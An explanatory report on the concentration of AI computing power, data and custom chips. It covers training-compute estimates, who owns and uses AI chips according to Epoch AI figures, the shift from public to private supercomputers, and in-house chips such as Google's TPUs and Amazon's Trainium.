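# The concentration of computing power, data and custom chips in AI research

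## The resources and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence research depends on computing power, data and specialised chips, which are spread very unequally among the organisations that do it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 university researchers what they could use for a single experiment, and the typical answer was four chips for several days. The large firms also hold data that outsiders cannot get, and several of them design chips for their own use.

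The concentration of computing resources matters more to researchers who train models from scratch than to those who adapt existing models or study how they behave, because training from scratch takes far more equipment.

### What training takes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model's outputs fit the examples. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first and usually largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from a large and varied body of data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and a good deal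 of human labour.

Pre-training datasets contain billions or trillions of examples, most of them from the internet, and developers have to filter them and remove duplicates. Anyone with the means can crawl the public web, but holders of proprietary data either keep it to themselves or release it only on their own terms.

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large matrices, and an AI chip is a processor built for that job. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for computer graphics. Nvidia dominates the GPU market, and Google's equivalent chip is the tensor processing unit (TPU).

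A single chip doesn't have enough memory to train a large model, however long it runs. During training it has to hold the model's weights and, for each weight, several more numbers that record how to adjust it. Khandelwal and colleagues found no setting in which a single chip of any type they tried could train a model of 6.9 billion parameters. Engineers therefore split the model over several chips, which must constantly exchange results, and slow links between them leave expensive chips idle. Of the researchers in the same survey, 41% said that their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. A university in that position can own dozens of GPUs and still be unable to use more than a handful on one model.

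The AI supercomputer is at the other end of the scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system on a single campus that can support the training of large models and that had at least 1% of the speed of the leading system when it first went into operation. The threshold therefore rises for new systems as the leading ones get faster, but older systems still count.

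Such machines need specialists in parallel computing to split a model across chips, and often an engineer to fix hardware that fails during a run. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, point out that doctoral research is mostly done by individuals or small teams, which seldom include people with these skills. A grant that pays only for chips does not provide this expertise.

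AI chips also need electricity. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as the standard unit of comparison, draws up to 700 watts. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts in total, and cooling and other overheads add roughly 8% in an efficient data centre. Ten thousand H100s therefore need about 14 megawatts. xAI's Colossus, the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use.

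### Units

In AI research, "compute" means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation a task uses. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Researchers measure training compute in total FLOP and chip speed in FLOP per second. Manufacturers quote a peak speed, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. In the 16-bit format common in training, Nvidia's older A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second and the H100 at 989 trillion.

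Since chips differ so much, the number of GPUs alone is a poor measure of computing power. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. Each RTX 3090 peaks at about 70 trillion FLOP per second, so the four together have less than a third of the peak speed of one H100.

Analysts deal with the problem by counting in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. It uses the 16-bit figure for chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed, so national and sector-wide totals do not show where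 the chips are or how they are connected. A thousand H100-equivalents in one hall, with fast links, can train a model that the same thousand scattered over a hundred campuses cannot.

### From model size to training time

The standard estimate of training compute, C, needs two numbers, the model's parameters P and the training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, and brings the total to six. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens are counted each time.

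The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters at every step. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should count only the active ones. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, because firms need it to work out which legal duties apply to them.

Training time, T, follows from the number of chips N, their peak speed H and their utilisation U, which is the share of peak speed that they reach in practice:

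T = C / (N × H × U)

Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, according to Epoch AI, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other.

Take a model of 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. It needs 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a small model by current standards, close to one in the Commission's annex that has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22. (Parameters alone are a poor guide: another model in the annex has only 600 million but trained on 36 trillion tokens, and took 1.3 × 10^23.)

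| | Eight A100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 312 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Speed of all chips at 40% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^18 |
| Time for 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | about 2.7 years | about 6 hours |

Eight A100s reasonably represent a university group's resources, since Khandelwal and colleagues put the common academic range at one to eight GPUs. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is modest for a large firm. The firm's cluster is about 4,000 times faster, so it finishes in six hours what would take the university group 2.7 years. The firm's team can find a mistake and start again the same day, whereas a doctoral student who learns of it after 2.7 years has probably run out of funding.

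The 40% utilisation figure is an assumption, and a small group's actual utilisation could be much higher or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues timed real training steps and found that, with default software settings, training took six times as long as it would at full utilisation. Careful tuning made training 4.3 times faster on average. Applied to the example, these results suggest that the eight-A100 run would take between a year and a half and more than six years. This range is rough because the averages cover several kinds of chip and mostly smaller models.

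Published figures for training compute normally cover only the final model. The Commission, for instance, lets firms leave out exploratory projects and failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer therefore needs much more equipment than the formula suggests.

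The figures for many commercial models are also outside estimates. Epoch AI grades its estimates as "confident" (within a factor of about three either way), "likely" (a factor of ten) or "speculative" (a factor of about 31). Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 rests on second-hand reports and is graded "speculative". Errors of that size would not eliminate a thousandfold gap between a firm and a university, but they could change the ranking of two firms.

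### Owning, renting, using and downloading

Statements about who "has" compute or who "has access to" AI can mean four quite different things.

The owner of chips decides who may use them and at what price. Epoch AI's ownership figures credit chips to the company that controls them, even when others use them. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in these figures because they rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, although Google also competes with Anthropic. Yet OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Ownership is therefore a poor measure of who can train a large model today, but a better measure of who could deny others the chips to do so.

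Renting chips gives researchers full use of them for as long as they can pay, including to train a model from scratch. The difficulty for universities is the price. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, and the cost of reserving one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. Of the researchers they surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

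A person who uses a finished model through an interface needs no AI chips of their own. The developer's computers receive the prompt and return an answer, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. This access is enough to test how a model behaves and to build products on it. The developer keeps the weights and can change or withdraw the model.

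With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters and others run the model on their own machines. They can examine the inside of the network and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data of their choice. This work takes chips, but far fewer than pre-training, and it is mostly what academics do. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70–80% of respondents used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, while 17% pre-trained models with under a billion parameters. Developers often release weights without the training data or the code, so a group may be able to study a model closely but not have what it needs to make the next one.

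### The organisations

The hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. They rent out chips, supply their own AI laboratories and run products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI calls the split between these uses quite unclear. Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI tracks five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to hyperscalers, so figures for their parent companies overstate what the laboratories can use.

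Universities' resources vary widely, even within R1, the top official US category for research activity. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) analysed 146 R1 universities and found median spending on computing research of $14.9 million a year in most states, compared with $6.1 million in the states that qualify for EPSCoR, a federal programme to build up research capacity. It found little systematic data on regional universities and undergraduate colleges, which have the least equipment, because the main survey of the field covers only departments that grant doctorates.

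Non-profit laboratories and start-ups have resources between those of universities and hyperscalers, though some grow beyond that range. OpenAI began as a non-profit and Anthropic as a start-up, and by Epoch AI's median estimates each used more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### Where the concern came from

Concern about concentration began with data. In 2012, *Critical Questions for Big Data*, by boyd and Crawford, described a new digital divide between the "Big Data rich" and the "Big Data poor". Both worked at Microsoft Research at the time. They were writing about social science, where scholars had begun to study society through social media and the companies that ran the platforms decided who could see which data. Twitter gave a few companies its full stream of public posts, while most researchers got a sample of about 10% or 1% and could not check how it was drawn.

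They argued that three consequences would follow. Outsiders could not reproduce or evaluate what insiders published. Rich universities would buy access and send their students to work inside the companies, widening the gap between scholars. And researchers with privileged access would tend to avoid questions that might annoy the company and make them lose the data. They relied on reasoning and examples and did not measure how large any of these effects were, but all three worries have come back in the debate about chips.

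Chips became important in the same year, when a neural network trained on GPUs won a well-known image-recognition contest. Until then, most AI researchers had used similar general-purpose hardware and competed on ideas. By 2019 a New York Times article predicted a field of "haves and have-nots", although the leading AI supercomputer that year, Summit, belonged to a US national laboratory. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), a study of conference papers, introduced the term "compute divide" for the gap between large technology firms and non-elite universities. Besiroglu and colleagues later used it for the gap between industry and academia as a whole, which is now the usual meaning.

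### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use chip sales, company accounts and announcements of new data centres to work out who holds computing capacity, but these sources leave large gaps. The dataset that Pilz and colleagues assembled covers an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Researchers also use catalogues of notable models to identify who built them and to estimate what they cost.

Published papers show which institutions take part in research and what hardware they report. They do not show the projects that groups gave up because they lacked chips. Surveys can cover those projects, but the people who choose to answer may not be representative. Neither method can separate the effect of compute from that of money, talent or reputation. A few studies try to do so by comparing fields or institutions before and after a sudden change in the equipment they needed or could use.

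Usage records from shared public computers show who benefits when a government pays for the machines. Capable models built outside the largest firms provide evidence of how much equipment is strictly necessary. The evidence on whether the gap will last consists of trends in cost and efficiency, and economic arguments about which will have the larger effect.

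## Who owns and who uses AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined peak speed of about 20 million H100s, roughly triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Everyone else's stock more than doubled, from less than 2.5 million H100-equivalents to almost 6 million, but the hyperscalers bought faster.

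Google owns the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs that Google designed. Meta owns about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own a little over a third of the world total.

The "neoclouds", younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, own fewer chips than the hyperscalers. CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI's two sites near Memphis held about 550,000, and Tesla reported 120,000 for training in September 2025. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of the remaining chips. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of them, in some cases through national AI projects outside the United States, which brought in 15% of Nvidia's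 data-centre revenue in 2025. The remainder also includes any chips that universities own.

### How the ownership estimate works

Hyperscalers rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI first estimates how many were sold, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, and then works out who bought them.

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute. In several quarters of 2024 and 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. It did not give each company's share, so Epoch AI takes the split from financial analysts. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that total, which puts Microsoft at roughly 21% of data-centre revenue. The same method gives Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

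The analysts' figures stop around the beginning of 2025, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power that year as in 2024, so Epoch AI checks the figures against the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of its capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely for a company rapidly expanding its AI infrastructure, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It gives Oracle, which analysts barely cover, a share of 7–8%, largely because Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's and went mostly to computing equipment.

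A company's share of revenue slightly understates its share of chips if it gets a discount. Suppose that hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than other buyers. Each dollar they spend then buys more chips than the average dollar does, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d at 5–10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

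The owners of other makes of chip are easier to estimate. Epoch AI assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to the companies themselves and Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group. It assigns most of AMD's chips to Meta and Microsoft, based on one research firm's figures, which it does not fully trust. It then runs the whole calculation many times, with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and reports the median.

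The estimate is more reliable for the hyperscalers as a group than for any one of them. Nvidia's statements to investors limit the possible error in the combined figure, but the split between Amazon and Google depends on a few analysts. In an earlier version of the estimate, Epoch AI found that the five companies' share of the world's compute had risen from about 60% to about two-thirds. The revision changed both figures by several percentage points but barely changed the size of the increase.

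The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. For most of 2025, four hyperscalers, excluding Meta, accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, all five, including Meta, accounted for only slightly more than half, because sales to other customers had grown faster. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds, partly by investing in them, to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating the market.

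### Who uses the chips

One company may own an AI chip, another may own the building that houses it, and a third may use it. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, and OpenAI uses the chips. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out to others. Meta owns over two million H100-equivalents but signed contracts in 2025 to rent more capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

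In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five frontier developers can use, regardless of who owns the chips. The estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The table gives median estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
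| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The quality of the evidence also varies widely across the five rows, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains in detail.

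OpenAI's figure is among the best supported because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts gigawatts into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

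The main source on Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's custom chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Satellite and company data on Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, offer some support for the memo's capacity figure. That campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

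Google DeepMind's total involves the most guesswork. Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% were installed and running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

Epoch AI's estimate that DeepMind accounts for 46% of Google's machine-learning compute is based partly on a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of that compute serves the cloud business. Some of the cloud half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and some of the other half runs advertising, search and other services that have little to do with DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. It puts DeepMind's overall share between about a third and two-thirds.

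Meta's laboratory competes for chips with the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. These systems are also large neural networks, and they support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory uses about half of Meta's working chips, plus a small amount of rented capacity. It calls this estimate rough because Meta publishes no breakdown.

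The estimate for SpaceXAI is less uncertain because it draws on company statements and satellite images of the Memphis sites, although the documentation gives a slightly higher median (635,000) than the announcement (615,000).

OpenAI and Anthropic also reach customers through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which run the two companies' models on their own cloud services. Epoch AI's total for Anthropic includes this computing, which Anthropic pays for. Its total for OpenAI, which did not pay for this computing, probably leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter.

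These figures all measure capacity. Epoch AI counts a chip as used if the developer can call on it, even when it is idle, and even busy chips run well below their peak speed. Much of the capacity also serves customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Its researchers therefore had the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s, compared with two and a half for a university group with eight A100s.

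### How much of the world's compute frontier developers use

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's working compute depends on how many of the 20 million sold were already running, since chips can spend weeks or months in transit, storage or installation. If the delay was three months, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38% of them. If it was six months, only 12 million were running and the share would be closer to half, although the estimates for Google and Meta would also fall. Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI alone 10–15%.

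Epoch AI does not fully account for the remainder, but suggests that it may go to smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, recommender systems, and work on images, sound, robotics and biology. Much AI hardware is therefore outside the frontier laboratories, but most of that hardware is still inside large companies, and nothing suggests that much of it is available for academic use.

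Frontier AI companies' share of the world's compute is probably growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the two companies can outgrow the industry only while there are other users to displace. After that, their growth depends on how fast the world can produce chips, and AI companies' capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

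Chips were so scarce in 2026 that AI companies turned to direct competitors for them. In May, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October, although Google owns more AI compute than anyone else. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs, so it will own some of its chips rather than renting them all. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of the year and May. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause, and universities that rent by the hour have to bid in the same market.

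### From public to private supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues traced the ownership of about 500 individual AI supercomputers. They searched the web for announcements in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, and checked the candidates by hand. After they removed duplicates, planned systems and doubtful cases, 470 remained for the ownership analysis.

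Companies' share of the combined performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The two groups jointly owned the small remainder.

The largest machines show the same change. Among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started work, the performance of private ones grew 2.7 times a year and that of public ones 1.9 times. Over six years the difference compounds:

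(2.7 / 1.9)^6 ≈ 8

The ratio of private to public performance therefore rose about eightfold. Public machines had started out ahead, so part of that increase only closed the gap. By March 2025, the largest public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, because combining growth rates from opposite ends of the two 90% intervals gives increases from twofold to 35-fold.

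| Date | Leading system | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3,500 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2023 | Frontier | US government | 14,600 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,600 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Colossus had about 57 times the peak speed of Summit and cost 35 times as much. It was faster partly because its chips were better and partly because xAI bought seven times as many. Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift from government to company ownership to a change in what the machines were for. Governments built Summit and its successors for many kinds of science and needed only a few such machines. Once language models began to earn money, companies could justify spending billions on one site and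 building dozens of others to serve their users.

The dataset misses most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage varies greatly by owner. It includes 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. One newly discovered system could change the shares noticeably. But companies publicise their machines less often than governments do, so most of the missing capacity is probably private. The true private share in 2025 may well have been above 80%, and companies may have overtaken governments earlier than the table shows.

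Public researchers can still rent time on private machines, but Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand chips can be too expensive for academics, even for a short period.

### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI has since replaced the supercomputer dataset with a database of AI data centres, built from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the database covered 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. The old dataset covered 10–20%, but the two measure slightly different things. A data centre in the new database can consist of several buildings up to about ten kilometres apart, which may not share a network, and its owner may divide it among several users. A site's total compute is therefore an upper limit on what one training run could use there.

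The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies have owned every site that held the record in this period. Amazon's New Carlisle campus took the record from Colossus 1 in June 2025 with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta followed, then Meta's Prometheus, which had reached 760,000 by May 2026. Colossus 2, the largest site in November 2026, has about 1.1 million, more than 300 times as many as the Summit supercomputer.

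This is faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. Extrapolating from Colossus, they estimated that the leading system would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and a million in June 2027. Their trend combined public and private machines, and they warned that private ones alone would give higher values.

The order changes when data centers are ranked by power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first in November with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and Stargate Abilene with 824. New Carlisle does less arithmetic per watt because it runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's latest. These figures are also capacities, and Epoch AI finds that average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with more than 2,200 megawatts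 by 2028.

### The United States and China

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance in the supercomputer dataset and China about 15%. The American systems that Pilz and colleagues found added up to 850,000 H100-equivalents, the Chinese ones to 110,000 and those in the European Union to 50,000. Britain, Germany and Japan, once prominent in public supercomputing, had marginal shares. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether that rise was real because the data included so few systems.

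China's share is much smaller in the ownership data. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. This estimate counts chips by buyer, at a date nine months after the one Pilz and colleagues used. They counted machines by location, in a sample where a few large systems strongly affect the results.

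The 5% also leaves out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Chinese buyers had bought roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia computing power through official channels since 2022, so they may have obtained more through smuggling. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which was legal in early 2026. Those chips are counted as the cloud company's in ownership figures.

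Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Its chips may do less useful work than their ratings imply, and the sites that use them are still comparatively small. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

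## Chips designed in-house

Google has the largest stock of AI computing power mainly because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts TPUs at around three-quarters of Google's holdings, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. Since Google holds a quarter of the world total, its TPUs make up nearly a fifth of all AI compute sold since 2022.

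### How a custom chip differs from a GPU

A custom chip is an AI chip that a firm designs for its own data centres, usually with a specialist partner. Google designs its TPU with Broadcom.

The core of a TPU is a fixed grid of small units that multiply and add. Inputs move across the grid, and each unit passes its running sum to the next, so the chip rarely has to fetch intermediate results from memory. The grid multiplies matrices very efficiently and does little else. Nvidia's GPUs are less specialised. They contain matrix units too, but alongside thousands of small programmable cores that can also run graphics, physical simulations or unusual neural networks.

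Google also designs the links between its chips. *TPU v4* (2023) describes a machine of 4,096 chips. Engineers wire 64 chips into a cube, four along each edge. Each of the six faces has 16 optical links, so 96 links lead out of the cube. They run to 48 optical switches, and every cube connects to each switch through two links from opposite faces. A switch has 128 working ports, enough for 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. Operators can reconfigure the switches to run a job on whichever cubes are working. A university that buys a server with eight GPUs gets fast links among those eight but has to build any larger network itself.

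A custom chip also needs its own compiler, the software that turns a researcher's program into instructions for the chip. Most AI code runs on Nvidia's chips first, so the designer has to make it easy to move. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) describes two tools that Amazon built for Trainium, its main AI chip. One automatically converts programs written in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, though not always efficiently. The other gives programmers detailed control over the order of operations and the use of memory. Anthropic and OpenAI need the second tool because, at their scale, the last 5% of performance justifies a lot of engineering. Reactor, a start-up, began moving one model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from Amazon staff and AI coding agents. Reactor still does most of its work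 on Nvidia hardware.

### Why only large firms design them

Designing a chip is a fixed cost, so it pays off only if the firm uses enough chips. If the design costs F and each chip saves s compared with buying someone else's, the firm breaks even after F / s chips.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a typical cost of $30–80 million for developing a new chip. TechSpot cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of $20,000–25,000 for a Trainium3 and about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia chip, a difference of $28,000–33,000. At that saving, a firm would recover $80 million after fewer than 3,000 chips, but this estimate is too optimistic because the development cost dates from 2019 and leaves out the compiler and the network, and the price per chip ignores differences in speed. If the whole effort cost $1 billion, the firm would need 30,000–36,000 chips to recover it, even if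 it saved the full price difference on each.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). At that rate, Amazon would install 36,000 chips in about six days, although the rate presumably includes Nvidia's chips as well. A university department with a few dozen GPUs could never install that many.

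The work a chip is designed for also has to be predictable. Hooker reports that development takes two to three years and that a chip makes economic sense only if it is used for more than three years. The designer therefore has to guess what kinds of arithmetic AI models will need five or six years ahead. Running finished models for paying customers is fairly predictable work. Bedrock, the Amazon service through which businesses use AI models, does most of its inference on Trainium, and Amazon (2026) expects the chip to save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. This is Amazon's forecast about its own product, but the multi-year orders described below suggest that large customers also find the chip worth using.

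### How many there are

Amazon is the only other hyperscaler whose own chips approach Google's in importance. Early in 2026, Amazon reported that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed" and that more than 500,000 were in Project Rainier, the cluster on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. These are chip counts, not H100-equivalents. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Amazon mainly on the company's disclosure, so it is not independent confirmation. By mid-2026, Amazon put its chip business's annualized revenue above $25 billion, up from $10 billion a few months earlier, but both figures include Graviton, a general-purpose processor.

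Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips because the two companies produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. In late 2025, The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* found that only Google and Amazon had widely deployed their own chips for training. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. Hsiao (2026), in *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative*, reported progress in June 2026 but gave no volumes.

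Omitting these chips probably changes the totals very little. Converting chips into H100-equivalents introduces more error, because chips also differ in memory and software reliability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

### Who else can use them

Until 2026, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them through Google's cloud. Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of that year, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Google did not name the buyers, and it still keeps most TPUs to use itself or rent out. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the first priority was to allocate what Google needed for its own frontier models. By October, Google had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers and agreements to offer the chips through Oracle and Crux AI, according to *Google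 Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). The head of Google's cloud business said demand came from AI laboratories, financial firms and other enterprises, and did not mention universities. Amazon plans to sell Trainium systems for customers' own data centres from late 2027.

Anthropic is the largest outside user of Google's TPUs. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic 扩大谷歌云 TPU 使用 赋能下一代 Claude 模型* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Google Cloud's announcement. A further deal in April 2026 added several gigawatts from 2027. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), citing a Reuters report on Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs and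 that Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of the total.

State of AI, which tracks frontier developers' contracts, lists 5 gigawatts of TPUs and up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium chips for Anthropic, but only up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia chips from Microsoft and just over 0.3 gigawatts from SpaceX. Most of these figures are upper limits, so actual deliveries may be lower. Still, the contracts show that a company can work at the frontier mainly on custom chips that others designed.

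Anthropic depends on Broadcom as both a supplier and a lender, and its prospectus warns that this double role creates potential conflicts of interest that could affect its access to computing power. If Anthropic defaulted on certain payments, much of what it owes under the lease could fall due at once. Anthropic has to disclose these risks to investors, and nothing in Dina's account suggests that Broadcom has used its position against the company.

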